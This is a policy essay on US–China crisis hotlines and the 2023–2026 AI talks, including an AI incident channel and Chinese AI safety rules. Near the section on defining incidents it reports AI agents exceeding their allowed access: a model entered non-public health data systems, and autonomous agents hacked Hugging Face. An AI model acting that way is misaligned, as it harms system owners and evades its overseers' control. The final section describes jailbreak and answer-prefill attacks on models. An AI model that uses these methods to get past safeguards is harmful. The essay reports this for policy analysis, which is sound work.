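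Both sides raised complaints at the reviews. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans complained, and that the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. The reviews also continued when relations were very bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight incidents around one of their ships in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the next review. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon lawyer objected because the review was the place to complain about such violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment. This annoyed their Soviet hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded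 Afghanistan.

The incident counts are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody has published how often the two fleets met, and if they had met 60 percent less often, incidents could have fallen from 100 to 40 without any captain sailing more carefully. Relations also improved generally at the 1972 summit where the two governments signed the agreement. Lehman's examples are more convincing because they come from the tense early 1980s and describe specific practices that changed after a meeting.

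The agreement did not stop deliberate provocation. Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian jets flew low over an American destroyer in the Baltic in 2016, as the U.S. Naval Institute notes. The two navies still held their yearly review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

### The American and Chinese lines

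China and the United States have most of the same arrangements on paper. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed an agreement to consult every year about safety at sea. Much of it came from the 1972 agreement, but it left out the ship-to-ship signals. A few months later the two governments set up a telephone link between their presidents.

The new arrangements were little help when a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided on 1 April 2001, about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its crew for 11 days. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The two militaries held a special meeting on the collision under the 1998 agreement, but not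 until September.

They added a telephone link between the defence ministries in 2008. In 2014 they agreed to notify each other of major military activities and adopted rules for encounters between their ships, including the missing signals. They extended the rules to encounters between aircraft the next year. None of this was legally binding.

The defence link worked well at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Beijing feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Retired officers and other private contacts passed this worry on to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, then used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

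But neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his Chinese counterpart in August 2022, during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which led China to suspend several military dialogues. China refused Austin's call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Its defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

President Xi promised President Biden in November 2023 that China would reopen the military channels. The following April, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart by phone, as Robertson (2024) reports in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an AI incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*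 (2026).

Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to follow this up. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) mentions an in-depth exchange on avoiding miscalculation. Neither reports a new line or a commitment to answer the existing ones. The United States calls the meeting annual, but it was only the fourth, and Freeman and McFarland date the working group to 2020.

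### Does a crisis line encourage recklessness?

Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders regard crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". On this view, American ships and aircraft operate close to China because Washington expects to resolve any accident through talks. A reliable line would make these operations safer for the Americans, who would then carry out more of them. Zhang (2025), of a Chinese government think tank, writes in *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management* that the United States stresses managing crises after they start as an excuse for its provocations, while China would rather prevent them by asking the Americans not to provoke it.

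This problem was smaller under the 1972 agreement. The Soviet and American navies both sailed worldwide and wanted open seas, so the rules protected each of them near the other's coast. American forces regularly patrol off China, but Chinese forces seldom patrol off California, so rules that make such patrols safer do more for the United States.

Americans reply that the patrols are lawful. The law of the sea gives a coastal state special rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, but the United States holds that foreign militaries may still operate there. China and several other states read these rights more broadly. The United States has never joined the convention that sets out these rights, though it says it follows the navigation rules. American commanders also dispute who is being reckless. In 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo said he believed Chinese crews were under orders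 to behave more aggressively, in the hope that American forces would leave.

American surveillance patrols off China evidently don't depend on a reliable hotline, although a better one might encourage a few more. Pedrozo cites reports that the flights had resumed by May 2001, after that year's collision. If the lack of a reliable hotline made Washington cautious, it should have been cautious then.

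Another explanation is that junior Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to Americans on their own, so everyone waits until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. This would explain the 12-hour delay in 2001 quite well. It explains 2023 less well, because China gave a political reason for refusing the call. A better-designed line could help officials who are waiting for instructions, but not leaders who think silence gives them an advantage.

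### Which lines get answered

Hotlines that work are used for routine communication. Staff at the nuclear centres talk every two hours, so nobody has to decide whether answering would be a concession. By contrast, Elmgren and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the US–China defence link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Routine use does not guarantee that calls will be answered, however. North and South Korea used their lines for daily business, but the North stopped answering from February 2016 until January 2018.

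Hotlines also work better when the person on duty can respond without making policy. Freeman and McFarland favour a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived while the leaders were still deciding what to say. Text similarly suited the Soviet leadership, because the Politburo probably drafted Kosygin's messages together.

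Talks should have a narrow subject and meet regularly. Godek and Elmgren draw this lesson from the 1998 maritime agreement in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, and add that both sides must see some value in taking part. Elmgren and Koh would also put civilians in charge, because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first. This is sensible advice for China, but military control is not always a weakness. The U.S. and Soviet navies kept meeting in the early 1980s, when most other military contacts between the two countries had stopped.

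The rank of the people a hotline connects seems to matter less. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests replacing the agreements between defence ministries with one between the two governments, which Beijing might be slower to suspend. But the link set up in 1998 connected the two presidents, and after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.

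However well a hotline is designed, it works only if the recipient wants to hear the message. Beijing took Milley's call in 2020, when it feared an attack. It refused Austin's in 2023, when it was angry about the balloon but had little reason to expect an attack. American officials had assumed that the link was meant for incidents like this, but the two sides had apparently never agreed on what counted as a crisis.

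## The official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, after nearly three years of interrupted talks, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not publicly defined what counts as an incident.

At a British summit in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss AI. In 2024 each government co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was about making AI safe, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries to develop it. These documents recorded both states' concern about AI but required nothing of them.

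### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. Chinese technical agencies also took part, so the common complaint that China sent diplomats to a technical meeting is only partly right. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator as supporting agencies.

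Geopolitechs suggests that China treated the meeting as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like the earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Their statements afterwards fit this account. The Americans reported raising concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry. In August 2024 the two sides agreed to hold a second round at an appropriate time, but it had not taken place when Biden left office.

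The presidents got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States had adopted this policy on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China's commitment in Lima was much the same as the one the official had requested.

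The Lima statement was an easy promise to make, though. Human control over a nuclear launch protects the government that adopts it, much as a coded lock does, and a Communist Party that worries about disobedient officers was unlikely to hand the decision to a machine. The statement probably described what China already did. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while American policy requires a human in actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. A leader could therefore comply with the statement while relying on an AI system's mistaken warning of an attack.

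### From diplomats to trade negotiators

The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025, although Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation when he met President Trump in South Korea that October. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. CSIS found the discussion of AI and chips surprisingly muted. Trump raised cyberattacks and told reporters that Xi had responded by bringing up American ones.

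Trade negotiators then took over from diplomats as the main coordinators on AI, according to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysts thought this was practical because the trade teams met often and had a stable channel, but they expected it to shift the talks towards export controls. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

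Relations were poor in the weeks before the meeting. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

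Eleven days after Gonzalez's article, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes the treasury secretary as hoping for "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". Xinhua mentioned only that the talks had covered AI-related issues. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not say at the time whether it accepted the proposal.

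Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations and promised to follow up through those consultations. Four days later the foreign ministry referred to an inter-governmental dialogue on AI "and other channels", so it is unclear which part of the Chinese government is in charge. The trade talks had already reached their eighth round, so AI now has a place in a regular series of meetings, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks too.

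### Two texts of the same agreement

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results late on the last night of the visit, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments. The passages differ in only a few places, so the negotiators had evidently agreed on a text.

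| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
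| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreed name for the technology | "Super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The differences in the middle of the table are small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Before the summit, Bessent was already describing the dialogue as established.

The White House reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and so did Guo when he discussed the dialogue on 28 September. Perhaps Xi agreed to the term as a courtesy and his officials ignored it, or perhaps the White House overstated what he had agreed to.

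The name could cause confusion in an emergency. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI. A Chinese duty officer who took "SI" in the researchers' sense could conclude that no system had ever been capable enough to cause an "SI incident". The two governments can easily avoid this by writing a definition.

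The Chinese government listed the AI agreement seventh of eight results. The order is only weak evidence of its priority, but neither government presented the dialogue as a major commitment. CBS News reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its working groups for helping to keep disputes from escalating.

When a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Neither government, then, wants the dialogue to become a system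 of rules for the world, China because it prefers the United Nations for that role and the United States because it does not want such a system at all.

### What would count as an incident?

American officials have described the scope of the channel in at least three ways. In New York, Bessent spoke of AI incidents that could affect national security. The White House text refers to "SI incidents". By November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), Bessent was describing a way for either government to quickly report a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, Axios, 2026) still described a system that the United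 States would "propose", which suggests that much of the negotiation was still to come.

Two recent cases show why the definition matters. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither case involved a Chinese target, so Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about either. But if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform, Beijing could easily have suspected an attack by the American government. A prompt warning would then have been valuable, and it would have had to come from the United States.

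The company would also have to warn its own government first, because a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Lim and Kok say the private sector is what the proposal is missing. If OpenAI took three days to understand what its agents had done and a fourth to tell Washington, even an instant message to Beijing would arrive on the fifth day.

A rule that each government reports on "its" models has another gap. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them. If a criminal in a third country used such a model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might learn of it after the Americans did. The reverse could happen with American models whose weights are published. The channel would work better if either side could use it to ask questions as well as send alerts.

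Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides needed named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thought the channel could be useful without strategic trust, because it rests on vulnerabilities both countries share. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that it was easily achievable but doubted whether the governments would use it effectively. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The history of US–China military hotlines supports this advice.

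### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, and practices for keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese summary of the September agreement lists neither subject.

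Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. AsiaOne reported both statements. The two governments do not seem to have published a joint text, so it is hard to say which version Xi accepted, or whether he would describe the agreement the same way.

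A leader who refuses to let a machine start a war gives up nothing, so the narrow rule is self-protective, like the Lima statement. The broad rule would cover a drone choosing its target in a battle. A military that waits for a person to approve each strike could lose lives and aircraft to an enemy that doesn't wait, and violations would almost certainly go undetected because satellites can't show whether anyone approved a strike. If "major" stays undefined, both governments can comply with the agreement by applying it only to decisions their leaders would never have delegated.

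It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and there seems to be no public report of the exchange since. They could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since ChinaTechNews.com reported beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it. If neither happened, the two governments missed the only deadline in their agreement.

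Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of 2026. Bessent called the frequency of these meetings historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). AsiaOne expects the presidents to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce in Miami, and mentions no plans for AI. The wider summit is unlikely to address AI either. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda, and Stan writes that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

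Almost everything the two governments have agreed so far belongs to the first level of adoption.

| Norm | Words | Own rules | Practice | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Both governments, 2024 | US policy since 2022; apparently no published Chinese rule | Probably followed by both | None |
| Humans take part in major military action | Spoken agreement, by Bessent's account | US directive on human judgment in using autonomous weapons; no new rule announced by either side | Not visible from outside | None |
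| Each side warns the other of serious AI incidents | Both governments, 2026 | No procedures announced | No known alert | None |
| Developers test advanced models before release | US plan to exchange methods | Mostly company policies in the US, state rules in China | Varies by developer | None by the rival |

The two existing American rules in the table are older than the agreements with China, so the talks did not produce them. The incident channel is the only new arrangement, and the two governments could raise it to the third level fairly quickly by exchanging test messages.

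### Which side holds the norm?

In public, the Chinese president has sounded more cautious than the American one. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. The contrast was the same in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). It was already visible in February 2025, when China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris and the United States refused to.

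American work on AI safety goes well beyond what the president's speeches cover, although the speeches alone would suggest that China was trying to pass a safety norm to the United States. Since 2023 the leading American developers have published policies on testing their models for dangerous abilities, and a centre in the US Commerce Department has tested both American and Chinese models. Bessent offered to exchange these practices, so his government was willing to share methods with China that it was reluctant to require of its own companies.

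The two accidents described above also came from American developers. Testing did not prevent them, and it contributed to the Australian one. But OpenAI acknowledged that case publicly. A developer that discloses accidents will look more dangerous than one that hides them, so we can't conclude from the public record that American laboratories are less safe than Chinese ones.

Each government tends to support the norms that restrict it least. The general principle of "human control" does not require any Chinese company to delay a product, and Lim and Kok note that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A larger role for the United Nations would constrain the leading country most. The United States prefers voluntary exchanges, which leave its companies free to keep their lead. Both governments may be sincere, but their positions are weak evidence of what they would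 give up for safety.

It is therefore hard to credit either side with passing the norm to the other. Xi had been calling for human control for weeks when Bessent announced the military agreement, and Bessent had put human judgment on the American agenda before he left for Shenzhen. The 2024 nuclear statement clearly originated with the United States, but the 2026 agreement could have come from either side, which may have made it easier for both to accept.

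### Chips as a bargaining issue

Sceptics suspect that China takes part in AI safety talks mainly to get better chips. The United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to complain about the restrictions. China has some reason to think that negotiation can loosen them. In 2025 Washington blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again during trade talks in which it wanted Chinese rare earths. Bessent said the H20 had been a bargaining chip. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. The American and Chinese officials who negotiate on trade now also handle AI.

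The events of autumn 2026 are partial evidence against this suspicion. The two sides kept chip controls out of the September talks. Then, on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and, if Bessent is right, agreed to the rule on military AI. A government interested only in chips might have refused to discuss anything else.

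But the same meeting covered trade, and refusing would have put at risk the tariff cuts that China still wanted and that the presidents were due to settle in Miami. Because the governments discuss AI together with trade, China's willingness to keep talking is weak evidence of how much it values the AI discussions.

Looser chip controls may also have become less attractive to China. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip supply, though he thought they were many years behind. The new limits on renting chips suggest Washington still saw considerable Chinese demand for the best American hardware. Both can be true if Chinese companies want better chips than they are allowed to buy.

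The November restrictions fit part of Chris McGuire's advice to tighten export controls. But pressure changes behaviour only if the other side knows what would end it, as China did over the uranium plant in Iran. Bessent presented the chip limits as a way to keep the American lead and did not say that safer Chinese conduct would ease them. He also said competition would not affect the military agreement. If the two issues are separate, the chip controls may slow Chinese AI but give Beijing no reason to adopt a safety norm.

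### What former officials hope to learn

The other main complaint is that the talks produce statements but no obligations, which is a fair description of the results so far. Harjani expects little change in the competition itself, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, replied in September that no single meeting could solve all the problems and that substance would come only after trust. He had a point then, but his argument weakens with each meeting that ends without definitions or procedures.

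In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), some former US officials defend the talks for a different reason, the insight they offer into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On this view, the United States can benefit even if China never adopts any safety norms. A Chinese official's questions may reveal which accidents worry Beijing, and a list of delegates shows which ministries have a say.

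As in the Soviet talks on germ weapons, Chinese delegates who don't know what their own military or leading laboratories are working on can mislead the Americans without meaning to. American officials would need to compare what they hear with intelligence, published research and tests of Chinese models.

When Americans publicly defend the talks as a way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities, they can also undermine the talks, which will look to Chinese security officials like an attempt to gather intelligence. That gives China a good reason to keep sending diplomats and trade negotiators, who have few technical secrets to reveal, and to keep its engineers at home.

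## Unofficial contacts and the growth of AI safety rules in China

Chinese engineers may stay away from the official talks, but Chinese AI scientists, some of whom advise their government, have met foreign colleagues regularly since 2023. These meetings are the closest equivalent in AI to the Pugwash conferences. Chinese regulators began to write about AI escaping human control in the same years, but, as with Pugwash, it is hard to show that conversations among experts led to a government's decision.

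### Who meets, and what they have asked for

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four.

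| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, outside audits, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines": no AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
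| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, and red lines that an international body could verify |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyber and biological attacks that use AI, stronger safeguards on frontier models, better testing |

Under the Beijing red lines, a company that stopped using AI to improve its models would have fallen behind one that carried on, and nobody could have checked whether companies were complying. The London signatories mainly asked states to protect themselves from third parties. They warned that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Washington and Beijing already fear such groups, so this newest statement is the easiest for them to accept.

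Some signatories work for AI companies. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two. Nobody from DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, signed any of the first four statements. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a narrower dialogue on military AI since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, led the early rounds. In 2020 they wrote about targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack and about keeping people in charge of such weapons. Participants had worked on human control for years before Biden and Xi met in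 Lima and endorsed it for nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but American officials had also asked China directly for that commitment, and the public record doesn't let us separate the effect of the dialogue from that of the official requests.

The third channel is day-to-day work between research groups. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, follows Chinese AI policy for English-speaking readers and brings foreign researchers to a yearly safety forum in Shanghai. In October 2026, its delegation to San Francisco briefed technical staff at OpenAI (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Ideas can move in both directions through a group like this.

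### How close the participants are to power

The Chinese participants have good access to their government by the standards of the Cold War dialogues. Fu Ying spent her career in the foreign ministry. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance. Xi wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment describes people like these as policy entrepreneurs who had spent years positioning themselves inside China's AI governance circles.

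After the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines, but don't name them, and enthusiasm at a meeting doesn't commit officials to act.

Wei Kai may be the signatory with the clearest link to a later decision. He directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry think tank that tests AI models. His name and a CAICT colleague's are on the Shanghai statement in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

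Access through unofficial contacts may not bring influence. In an article on the 2025 revision of China's safety framework, Geopolitechs observed that academics were still debating AI governance intensely while the government had become more cautious, and that much of the debate seemed to have little effect on policy. Unofficial contacts also depend on official permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience in October 2026 that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

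American participants also have an access problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine US bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or making decisions about their release. Even if a Chinese scientist persuaded every American in a dialogue, the scientist would not know which body's policy might change.

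### What China has written down

The main Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), published the first version in September 2024. Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China #17* that this version already covered frontier risks. The framework's drafters wrote that AI might one day acquire resources, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people.

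The committee has revised the framework every September since. In 2025 it made preventing loss of control one of the guiding principles and sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. The committee added a long appendix on AI agents to the third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface it notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether progress could outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. In the same document, the committee makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

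No version of the framework is binding, but a company would be unwise to ignore it. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview published by the Chinese-language site 华侨网, Chinese law professor Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the second version could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations.

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. In December 2024, 17 developers signed AI Safety Commitments on matters such as testing models for weaknesses and being open about safety. These resembled the promises that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier, but left out the promise to set risk limits and hold back any model that exceeds them. A new national AI safety association hosted a second round in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but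 DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

The most detailed Chinese text is a framework for managing frontier risks, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which a developer should not cross. The laboratory also published tests of leading models for abilities such as helping with biological weapons, deceiving their users and replicating themselves. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line.

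The China AI Safety and Development Association, which hosted the second round of commitments, also gives foreign safety institutes a body to talk to. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as their counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is a network of existing organisations with no power to regulate, and so far it has mostly represented China abroad.

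Since 2022 China has set binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, but regulators have concentrated on social stability and data security rather than frontier risks. Developers must register their models and assess their safety before offering them to the public. *AI Policy in China*, a published talk, points out that regulators could apply these requirements to frontier risks if they became concerned about them.

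Dialogue and engagement don't seem to have passed AI safety norms to China yet. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect there in January 2026. Its first article on AI commits the state to supporting research and improving risk monitoring but gives developers no new duties. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an April order from the industry ministry and nine other institutions that requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects for ethical problems. These committees could in principle examine a dangerous frontier model, but none of these rules appears to require a developer to check whether its model could help make a biological weapon, or to withhold a model that could.

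More rules may follow. Legal scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may set stricter rules for riskier models that anyone can download.

### What the developers do

The Chinese companies were behind the best American ones on safety in 2025, but about level with the rest. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were in the next tier with xAI and Meta. All five had major gaps in their safety policies and in what they disclosed about risk tests.

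Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five American developers, including the two in that tier, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It names no Chinese developer as having done so. Some of the frameworks lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also asked Anthropic, the company it praises most, to reverse changes in the latest version of its policy. Outsiders can at least read these policies and criticize them.

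The record on the Seoul promises is similar. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that companies around the world had kept them unevenly and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Zhipu, one of those signatories, had not published the policy it promised, although its chief executive had also signed the Beijing red lines two months before Seoul.

Outside tests of the models also favour the American companies, with some complications. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing centre found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In November 2026 other testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost always refused direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. But when the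 testers wrote the opening of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 percent of requests.

Part of this gap comes from publishing the weights. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write the start of its answer, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can block this. An American open-weight model could be vulnerable in the same way. But openness probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because one of the American models in the 2025 tests also had published weights. That comparison also came from an agency of the rival government and is now more than a year old.

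Chinese testers have been critical too. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models from several countries. Early in 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold. The scores rise when models become more capable as well as when safeguards weaken, so the increase doesn't show that developers became more careless.

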